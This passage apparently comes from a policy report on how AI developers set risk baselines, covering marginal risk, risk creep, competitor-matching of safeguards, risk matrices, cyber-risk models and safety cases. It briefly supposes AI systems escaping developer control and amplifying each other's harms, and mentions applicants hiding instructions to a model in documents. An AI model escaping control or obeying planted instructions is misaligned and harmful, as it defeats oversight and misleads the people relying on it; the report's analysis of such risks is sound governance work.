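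Where an AI system would replace an existing process, that process is a natural baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing the two because the correct answers needed to score either one are often unavailable. For example, a hospital could check whether using an AI system to sort patients adds risk compared with the way its staff sort them now. A general-purpose model has no single predecessor to compare it with.

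### From open models to a moving frontier

Much of the current interest in marginal risk comes from a dispute about open models, whose weights anyone can download. When critics said these models could explain how dangerous pathogens work, defenders replied that people could already find such explanations on the internet. In an early policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others asked people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University.

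Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure with six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
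6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not establish by themselves that open models had added risk, but they were not necessarily wrong.

They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and nobody could withdraw them after release. Both judgments concern the models of early 2024, and in the security case they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

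Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the procedure as a way to decide whether to release a model. They wrote that it provides no way to weigh benefits against the added risk, ignores what is lost by not releasing a model, and misses dangers that nobody has thought of. They also allowed for several baselines, including hypothetical ones. For instance, an analyst might compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, provided they check how well the closed model's safeguards work.

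Closed models, one of their baselines, have changed a great deal since. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still bases precautions on a comparison with them. It calls for the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring if an open model exceeds the best closed models, and for standardised tests and shared safety guidance if it only equals them. This focuses attention on releases that go beyond existing closed models. But if the best closed models become twice as dangerous, an open model can become twice as dangerous too and still only equal them, so it would not face stricter precautions.

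An open release is also permanent, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model within hours by cutting off access. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this difference as a reason not to judge open releases only against other available models, and warns that doing so could let the overall risk from AI grow exponentially.

Alaga and Chen named the two kinds of comparison in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers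 can follow the second recommendation only if they have some view of how much total risk is unacceptable, which neither baseline provides.

### How small increases add up

Suppose each of a developer's models replaces the one before, and each may be 10% riskier than its predecessor. If the first adds 0.05 points of risk a year, the nth successor may add

0.05 × 1.1ⁿ points.

If each model may be 10% riskier than its predecessor, the permitted risk after ten successors is 2.6 times the original. The table compares this rule with one that allows each model to be 10% riskier than the first.

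| Successors | Each up to 10% riskier than the last | Each up to 10% riskier than the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 points | 0.050 points |
| 5 | 0.081 points | 0.055 points |
| 10 | 0.130 points | 0.055 points |
| 20 | 0.336 points | 0.055 points |

A ceiling of 0.10 points, measured against a world without the developer's models, would also stop the growth. The seventh successor could add 0.097 points and pass, but the eighth, at 0.107, would fail even though it was only 10% riskier than the seventh.

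Stating increases in percentage points, as Koessler and colleagues advise, would slow the growth in risk without stopping it. If each release may add 0.01 points more than the last, the tenth successor adds 0.15 points and the hundredth 1.05. Whether the limit is set in percent or in percentage points, the total increase depends on how often the company releases models. A company that raises its risk by 10% every month could more than triple it in a year, and a company barred from making one large increase can split it into several small ones. A limit on the increase per year would close that loophole, though the risk would still rise every year.

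Using the first model as a fixed baseline shows that the tenth successor is 159% riskier, but it doesn't stop the risk from growing. To stop it, somebody still has to decide how large an increase is too much and set a limit.

Even with a pre-AI baseline, limiting the risk added by each company's own models does not limit the total risk added by the industry. To measure that total, someone has to compare the pre-AI world with a world containing every company's models. Ziosi and colleagues list this accumulation of risk across companies as an open problem, and observe that most mature safety-critical industries judge acceptability against a stable baseline.

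Companies have reasons to resist a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that a standard fixed in 2023 could disadvantage a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that a single company might be unable to sustain it. The world also becomes more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. The report also acknowledges that a moving baseline invites "risk creep", and that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

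These are good arguments against asking one company to keep the whole world's risk at its 2023 level. They are weaker against a fixed limit on the risk that the company's own models add, because the company can control that risk.

### When a company may match a less careful rival

A competitor's model is the most contentious baseline, because developers can use it to justify removing safeguards as well as releasing a new model. Several company frameworks allow the developer to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a terrorist refused by the developer's model will use the rival's instead, so the stricter safeguards burden the developer without protecting anyone.

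In an October 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI say that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but that this use of it is unusual. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest precedent they found is in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already handle may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

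To justify relaxing its safeguards, a company would have to establish three things.

A comparison with a rival's model assumes that the model really is as capable as it is thought to be. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only public claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

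It is hard to verify that a rival's safeguards are weaker, because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

To show that matching the rival would not meaningfully raise the total risk, the company has to say how large an increase would be meaningful, and then which safeguards it could relax, and how far, without exceeding that limit.

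If a company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each point, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a company that wants to cut costs has a motive to err in the same direction on all three.

For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three, without claiming that the list is complete:

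| Condition | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no extra help | Unlikely |

Some would-be attackers may not know about the rival's unfiltered model, because nobody advertises that a model is good at designing weapons. Suppose the model would add 0.80 points of yearly risk if every would-be attacker knew about it, but a quarter don't, so it adds about 0.60. If a better-known company drops its own filters to match, the attackers who hadn't heard of the rival can use that company's model, and the risk rises by up to 0.20 points.

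Switching models is usually easy, but an open model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, while the well-known closed one works in a browser. An attacker who already uses the closed model may therefore never switch. The two models may also have different strengths. If one is better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it, an attacker with access to both can do more than with either alone.

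Even if all these conditions hold, they concern people looking for a dangerous model, not people harmed by accident. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice or encourages a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people talking to it. A second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to this harm, even if the first company has already relaxed its safeguards.

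Similarly, if one system has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such systems escapes is about 2%, assuming their failures are independent. Williams and colleagues fear that the real risk could be higher, since escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. But if both systems share a hidden flaw, the second may add less than 1 percentage point, because it would mostly escape in the same circumstances as the first.

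There is still a reasonable case for matching competitors. If a rival has made a dangerous capability freely available and everyone knows it, filters that block the same capability mostly inconvenience honest customers, and the money might do more good elsewhere. But a rule written for this case also covers many cases that only look like it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count the models they expect from competitors as well as those already released, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

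### Two developers who match each other

Safeguards can decline even if neither developer wants to be the more reckless. Suppose developers A and B each sell a model that adds 0.05 points of yearly risk. Each has a policy that lets it relax its safeguards to match the other's, and does so whenever it can. If each could see the other's safeguards perfectly, neither would relax its own.

But each sees only part of what the other does, so suppose it overestimates the other's risk by 10%. They take turns to adjust.

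| Move | Developer | Rival's actual added risk | Estimate of it, and own new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.0500 points | 0.0550 points |
| 2 | B | 0.0550 points | 0.0605 points |
| 3 | A | 0.0605 points | 0.0666 points |
| 4 | B | 0.0666 points | 0.0732 points |
| 8 | B | 0.0974 points | 0.1072 points |
| 10 | B | 0.1179 points | 0.1297 points |

After ten moves, B's model is 2.6 times as risky as it was at the start, and each company can truthfully report that it only matched what it believed its competitor was doing. If the risks of the two models can be summed, together they now add about 0.25 points, up from 0.10.

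Safeguards would decline even if each company overestimated its rival's risk as often as it underestimated it, because the policy lets a company relax its safeguards after an overestimate but doesn't require it to tighten them after an underestimate.

Some companies promise to remain more protective than the rival they are matching. This helps only if the margin is large enough to offset the error in their estimate of the rival's risk. A developer that overestimates its rival's risk by 10% and then aims to be 5% safer ends up 4.5% riskier than the rival actually is, so the decline continues, but more slowly. To stop the decline, the developer would have to aim to be about 9% safer. Sharing information about safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, would reduce the error.

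A fixed limit of 0.10 points per developer, measured against a world without that developer's model, changes the sequence at move 8. B can go no higher than 0.10, A then rises to the same level, and the total stops at 0.20 points. The limit doesn't bring either company back to 0.05, and a lax limit would let their risks rise for longer before it had any effect. But the level at which they stop no longer depends on what either company believes about the other.

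Williams and colleagues write that this decline could be quick, if a single company abandons its safeguards and sets off a race to the bottom, or slow, if many small relaxations accumulate without anyone noticing. The arithmetic above is an example of the slow form, which is harder to catch because no company has to behave badly for it to happen.

### A small addition to a large danger

Some critics object to the idea of marginal risk itself. A laboratory might be so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless surely wouldn't make its own conduct acceptable.

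A laboratory with a 1% chance of causing an outbreak isn't excused because someone else creates an equal risk, and a correct calculation of marginal risk wouldn't excuse it either. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one outbreak is 1.99%, so the laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add alone. Other people's recklessness substantially lowers a company's marginal risk only when the harms overlap, meaning that the others would probably have caused the same disaster anyway.

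The critics also argue that, because the world has perhaps three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still hardly acceptable. This estimate of a developer's share works when risks are small. For example, if three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97% and each developer adds 0.98 percentage points, about a third of the total.

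It fails when risks are large. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whichever gets there first determines what happens, and has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. If it has, that AI prevents dangerous ones from arising later. The probability of doom with n developers is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ),

where 0.2ⁿ is the chance that none of them succeeds.

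| Developers | Probability of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 6 | 89.99% | 0.02 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points to a risk of 86.4%, about a thirtieth of the total. A sixth developer would meet a limit of 0.10 percentage points on added risk, even though the race it joined had a nearly 90% chance of killing everyone.

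Both the small figure and the large one are correct. The probability of doom falls by 2.88 percentage points if one of the three developers stops and the others carry on, and by 89.28 points if all three stop. Each developer can say that the other two would produce a probability of 86.4% without it. The three marginal reductions add up to 8.64 points, so more than nine tenths of the risk is not attributed to any developer.

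The 2.88 points are small only compared with the 86.4%. With about eight billion people alive, they represent roughly 230 million expected deaths, and they are nearly 30 times the invented developer's limit. The calculation also assumes that a third competitor doesn't make the other two hurry. If it does, the third developer's figure should include some of the extra risk from their haste.

If the developers care about surviving, they may not need much persuading to stop together. A company that raced alone would face a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, and few would choose that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. Trustworthy evidence that the others had stopped might therefore be enough to persuade each developer to stop. In the earlier example of two developers choosing between guarded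 release and vetted customers, an agreement needed policing because each gained by cheating whatever the other did.

### Responsibility for harm that others would have caused

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when each of several causes was sufficient to produce it. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each gunman can say that his shot made no difference. But if that excused both, nobody would be responsible for the killing. One solution is to judge the shots together as well as separately, since the man would have lived if neither gunman had fired.

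Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single company could have saved him by protecting its workers, because he would still have been exposed at the other four mines. At least four of the five companies would have had to act. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

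Judging the companies together explains why each can be to blame, but not what one company should do when the others refuse to change. A mining company can protect its workers without making other mines more dangerous, but an AI developer that withdraws might, if Anthropic is right, leave the field to less careful rivals. The developer could then have a good reason to continue and still share responsibility for the total risk, which would give it a reason to press for a limit that also binds its competitors.

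The asbestos cases don't settle how courts would treat AI companies, and Williams and colleagues leave the full legal analysis to others. But they think a developer would be especially exposed if it had recognised a risk, installed safeguards against it and later weakened them because a competitor had none. The developer could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

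## Whether differences in risk are easier to estimate than levels

The most practical argument for ranking options instead of holding developers to a limit on risk is that a limit requires an estimate of absolute risk, which nobody can yet make well for a frontier model. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier. Similarly, a developer might not know whether a release carries a 0.1% or a 4% chance of catastrophe, but still know that a better filter would make it safer.

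The scale can rank the two people because both readings contain the same error, which disappears when we subtract one from the other. If each person uses a different faulty scale, the comparison contains two errors and can be less reliable than either reading.

### Shared and separate errors

Suppose the invented developer is choosing between giving vetted customers the model without filters and giving the public the model with filters. To estimate the risk of either option, it has to guess how many terrorist groups would try to misuse the model and how much the model would help them. If there are three times as many groups as it thinks, its estimate of the added risk will be a third of the true figure for both options, and their order will stay the same. But it also has to estimate how often attackers would get past the filters, which affects only the public release, and how often they would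 fool the vetting staff, which affects only the release to vetted customers. An error in either of these estimates would distort the comparison.

The ranking is much more reliable if vetted customers get the same filtered model that the public would. Nearly every attack open to a vetted customer would then also be open to a member of the public, so selling only to vetted customers is safer whatever the numbers are.

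An error that multiplies both risks by the same factor, like the factor of 20 considered earlier, doesn't change their order but does distort the estimated difference between them. A marginal threshold depends on the size of that difference, so a developer that knows only the order of its options can't tell whether it meets the threshold.

### How often the ranking is right

Suppose the developer's best estimates are still 0.40% a year for guarded release and 0.25% for vetted customers, but each could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The 95% interval then runs from 0.04% to 4% for guarded release, and from 0.025% to 2.5% for vetted customers. Assume also that the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be half the true figure as double it. The standard deviation of each logarithm is

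σ = ln 10 / 1.96 ≈ 1.17,

and if the errors have correlation ρ, the chance that guarded release really is the riskier option is

Φ( ln(0.40/0.25) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The middle column of the table shows how accurately the developer must know the parts of each estimate that the two options don't share, such as how well the filters or the vetting work.

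| Correlation of the errors | Separate parts known to within a factor of | Chance that the ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 5.1 | 66% |
| 0.87 | 2.3 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 90% |

With independent errors, the ranking is only somewhat better than chance. To get the ranking right 90% of the time, the developer has to know how well each safeguard works to within a factor of 1.7, which is hard when attackers keep inventing ways around them.

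Suppose a regulator sets an absolute limit of 1% a year. The chance that guarded release lies below it is Φ(ln(1/0.40)/σ), or about 78%. Checking guarded release against this limit is therefore easier than ranking it against vetted customers, unless the errors in the two estimates have a correlation above about 0.87. This is because the limit is 2.5 times the estimate for guarded release, while the estimates for the two options differ by a factor of only 1.6. The chance of meeting the limit would be 98% with a limit of 5%, and 40% with a limit of 0.30%. At 0.30%, ranking would be easier even if the errors were independent.

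The risk estimates for some pairs of options share most of their errors. If the errors for unrestricted and guarded release were independent, there would be a 29% chance that adding filters and monitoring makes the model more dangerous, which is hard to believe. The argument for ranking is therefore strongest when the options are versions of one release, and weaker when they rely on different safeguards or on guesses about different companies.

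A ranking can also be useful with less confidence than applying a limit requires. A developer that must choose between two options, and can't learn more first, should prefer the one that is 61% likely to be safer, other things equal. A regulator would be unlikely to approve a release because it was 61% likely to be safe enough.

### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answers

MARIA, Chen and colleagues' framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, is designed to go further and avoid estimating the risk of either. The right answers may be unknowable, as when a judge detains a defendant and nobody learns what the defendant would have done on bail. They may also take years to emerge, cost too much to establish, or exist only in records that an organisation doesn't want to collect.

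The framework offers three kinds of comparison, and users can choose among them:

- **Predictability:** whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question.
- **Capability:** how well and how efficiently it does the task, judged by benchmarks or by agreement with human reviewers.
- **Interaction dominance:** how the systems fare against each other in games with automatic scoring, such as trying to change the opponent's mind.

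One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable.

In the case study, an organisation has two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and calls in a third if their weighted totals differ by too much. It wants to replace one of the two with a language model. The model scored each application ten times and also scored reworded versions. Both kinds of reviewer were consistent, but their scores differed systematically, and the model was slightly more sensitive to wording. It agreed with humans less than they agreed with each other. Using the model saved time, but there were signs that it might favour large vendors, and it created a new danger that applicants could hide instructions to the model in their documents.

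The study covers only the first two of the framework's four phases, so it doesn't reach an overall ranking. Under the framework's own rule, these mixed results would probably make the two processes incomparable. The measurements are useful for finding what changes when a model is added to the process, but they are weak evidence about harm, because a reviewer can be predictable by always making the same mistake, and two reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice. Chen and colleagues also have to assume that the human process carries tolerable risk and that the model brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards. A developer of frontier AI can't take either assumption for granted.

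### Cox on risk matrices and priority scores

Many organisations rank dangers with a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for probability and severity. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, accepts this format and gives "unlikely" probability with "high" impact as an example. The invented developer's four options, from 0.20% to 1.0% a year, might all fall in that cell, so the matrix would not rank them.

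The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, such errors can occur even when probability and severity are unrelated. When more severe hazards are less probable, a random ranking can be more accurate than the matrix.

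For example, suppose a probability counts as high in a risk matrix if it is above 50%, and a loss counts as high if it is above $50bn. A hazard is rated "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $15bn | Medium | $9bn |
| B | 40% | $35bn | Low | $14bn |
| C | 10% | $65bn | Medium | $6.5bn |

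The matrix ranks the worst hazard last. In each row, the probability in percent and the loss in billions add up to 75. Among all hazards with that sum, every one rated "low" has a larger expected loss than every one rated "medium", so a coin toss would pick the worse of a low and a medium hazard more often than the matrix does.

Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, says that risk matrices can be very useful when probability and severity rise together, but that in practice severity may commonly fall as probability rises. That pattern is plausible for AI, where minor misuse happens daily and catastrophes are rare or have never happened. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's warning using infections from blood transfusions, and still think a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

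Cox objects that priority scores can mislead when the effects of safeguards overlap. Organisations often score each safeguard by how much risk it removes, then buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. Suppose a developer can afford two of three safeguards, which would remove 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20 percentage points of risk if each were used alone. The first two stop mostly the same attackers, so together they remove only 0.45 points. The first and third stop different attackers, so together they remove 0.60. A developer who followed the list would buy the wrong pair, even though every score is exact. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to compare combinations of safeguards.

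### Attempts to estimate the level

Several research groups are trying to put numbers on the risk itself, mostly for cyberattacks, where there are more past incidents to learn from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

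expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The team first used incident reports, case studies and reviews by security experts to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve certain test problems. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

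Nine experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For every factor and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too much expert time, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. A computer drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the yearly loss.

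The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decreases. First, the simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Second, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare large losses and lowered the average. The second reason is an example of separate errors, because the team estimated the two sides of the comparison by different methods. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the change of method.

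On the ransomware model, where the human and simulated experts could be compared directly, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these gaps, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The humans' answers also varied widely, and one expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI.

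Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help with relative questions, such as which attacks defenders should tackle first, and this supports the argument for ranking. But the models can't yet rank the invented developer's options. The number of attackers and the damage they do are the same under guarded and vetted release, so errors in them largely cancel. The two options differ in how often attackers get access, which the models leave out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards, but they say they could add access as a further factor.

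Each of the nine models is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show how the probability of one depends on others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model can break into a company's network unaided. If it can, the yearly chance of a major attack is 2%, and if it can't, 0.5%. The overall yearly chance is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%. If a test result then raises the 20% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 1.7%, above a 1% limit.

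Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to track how close AI is to an intolerable level of risk. The networks would take inputs from benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, incident data and expert opinion, and could output the probabilities that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Analysts could also vary one input at a time to see which new capability would most increase the probability of intolerable risk.

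Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Nobody has a record of intolerable AI risks to check the results against, so they suggest indirect tests, such as whether a network would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. The problem is worse outside cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant history, and that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Even a perfect network would not settle how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question.

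### Safety margins

When an estimate is uncertain, a regulator can require it to fall well below the limit. The distance between them is a safety margin. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% sure that a release carries less than a 1% yearly risk. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, it has to be no higher than

1% / e^(1.645σ) ≈ 0.14%.

Guarded release, at 0.40%, and release to vetted customers, at 0.25%, are both well above the highest acceptable estimate. If the developer could narrow the uncertainty to a factor of three, that cutoff would rise to about 0.40%. Release to vetted customers would then pass easily, and guarded release would be right at the cutoff. This kind of margin for uncertainty rewards the developer for learning more about its model, which partly offsets the incentive a plain limit creates to avoid tests.

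Even a regulator who cares only about the average needs some margin. The 0.40% is a median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. But it can be much further above than below, so the average of the plausible figures is about 0.80%. A developer that compared its median with a limit of 0.50% would pass, although the average, which is the probability it should use for a bet, is over the limit.

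The EU's code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people switch off or get around. It should also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size. Two companies with the same limit and the same estimate could therefore reach opposite decisions because one requires 95% confidence and the other accepts 78%.

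## What a safety case must show about acceptable risk

A regulator who receives a developer's risk estimate also needs to know how the developer reached it and why it justifies deployment. Nuclear operators and railways explain both in a safety case, as Waymo does for its cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) specifies that a safety case argues that the system is "acceptably safe" to deploy, so completing one requires some view of how much risk is acceptable.

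### A safety case for the guarded release

Many safety cases are made up of claims, arguments and evidence, the three parts described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, an audit or some other record, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to a claim. The writer of a safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into narrower claims until each is small enough to check. The writer should also list the assumptions, which the argument needs but the evidence doesn't establish.

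Suppose the hypothetical developer's top claim is that its guarded release is safe enough to sell to the public for a year. The model would add 0.80 percentage points of yearly risk without safeguards and 0.20 with them, so the safeguards have to stop three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model would add at most 0.80 points | Laboratory studies of how much the model helps people, and expert estimates of how many groups would try | No more groups try than the experts expect |
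| The safeguards stop at least 75% of otherwise successful attacks | Hired testers made 400 attempts, and 80 got through | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
| Nobody can use the model without the safeguards | A security audit | No employee leaks the weights |
| The safeguards will keep working all year | Weekly tests, and a plan to withdraw the model if it fails them | The developer will follow the plan even when it costs money |

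If all four claims hold, the release adds at most 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 points. The testers got through 20% of the time, and 400 attempts are enough to make a true rate above 25% unlikely. The assumption about real attackers is weaker, and if they get through half the time, the release adds 0.40 points. A reviewer can trace the top claim down to that assumption and ask for better evidence, which is much harder with a report that gives only the final estimate.

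Even if every row of the table is correct, the top claim doesn't follow. The developer has shown that the release adds at most 0.20 points a year, but it needs another premise to conclude that this is safe enough. The release fails the marginal limit of 0.10 points but passes if the developer weighs benefits against a catastrophe priced at $1,000bn. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further.

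*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". The second phrase makes it clearer that an acceptance criterion is missing, but a developer still has to supply one.

### Absolute and relative top claims

Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims from marginal ones. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, such as summarising documents inside approved companies. They treat this as a placeholder for more specific claims. A marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as a named alternative, such as the version it replaces. They recommend using a marginal claim when nobody can measure absolute safety.

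An absolute claim can use a numerical threshold. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an organisation sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for an AI system, estimates the system's risk score at 0.18 and declares the system acceptable because its score is below the threshold. An outsider can check this criterion, but the score could be a probability of error or a weighted average of questionnaire ratings. The example doesn't specify a harm or a period, and the only basis for the threshold is that the organisation approved it.

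The example also leaves out the uncertainty in the score. Suppose the score of 0.18 is a failure rate. If it came from 9 failures in 50 tests, the 95% interval for the true rate would extend to about 31%, well above the limit. If it came from 90 failures in 500 tests, the interval would end at about 22%. Only the larger study gives much assurance that the system meets the limit. Lee and colleagues' fuller pattern for cases with thresholds requires an analysis of uncertainty and a justification for the choice of threshold, but a developer who followed the short example could easily skip both and still produce a case that looks quantitative.

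A safety case that makes a marginal claim must still address how much risk is acceptable. For the guarded release, the developer might claim that its model is no riskier than one a rival already sells. As with GAMAB, this makes the release acceptable only if the rival's model is acceptable too. Lee and colleagues' pattern for marginal claims therefore includes an argument that the alternative is a proper reference, based on its track record or on official precedent.

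In another of their examples, which lacks that argument, a new language model does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, and its developer concludes that it is "safe and acceptable". The results support only the claim that the new model is about as safe as the other two on those tests. To conclude that it is acceptable, the developer must also assume that somebody has already found ChatGPT and Gemini acceptable, and that the benchmarks cover the harms that matter.

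Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found that comparative claims frequently rely on a baseline without establishing whether anyone has assured its safety, or without giving a quantitative threshold. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

A developer still has to justify a capability threshold if it tries to avoid both kinds of claim by arguing that its model can't cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. Tests only show that a model's ability falls below some level, and the developer has to decide which level is too low for serious harm. For a weak model, this may still be the best argument available, since it needs no estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

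### Non-inferiority testing

No experiment can show that two systems are exactly equally safe. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an established one, and they use non-inferiority tests to solve it. They choose a margin, δ, and try to show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than that. For AI systems, the test is whether

harm rate of the new system − harm rate of the old system < δ.

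The evaluators start by assuming that the new system is worse by δ or more. They drop this assumption only if the data make it implausible, meaning that the upper confidence limit for the difference is below δ. A small, uninformative study therefore counts against the new system.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite bias, because it starts by assuming there is no difference. Lee and colleagues' pattern for updated systems requires "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version. If the harm rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, a test with 200 trials of each version will miss the change about four times in five, and a developer could improve its chance of passing by running fewer trials.

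The number of trials a non-inferiority test needs for each system is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (δ − d)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true harm rates of the old and new systems and d is p₂ − p₁. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a system that is worse by exactly the margin. The 0.842 gives a system with the expected harm rate an 80% chance of passing. Suppose the old system causes harm in 1% of trials and the margin is 0.2 percentage points.

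| True harm rate of the new system | Trials needed per system |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 12,900 |
| 1.0% | 30,600 |
| 1.1% | 128,500 |

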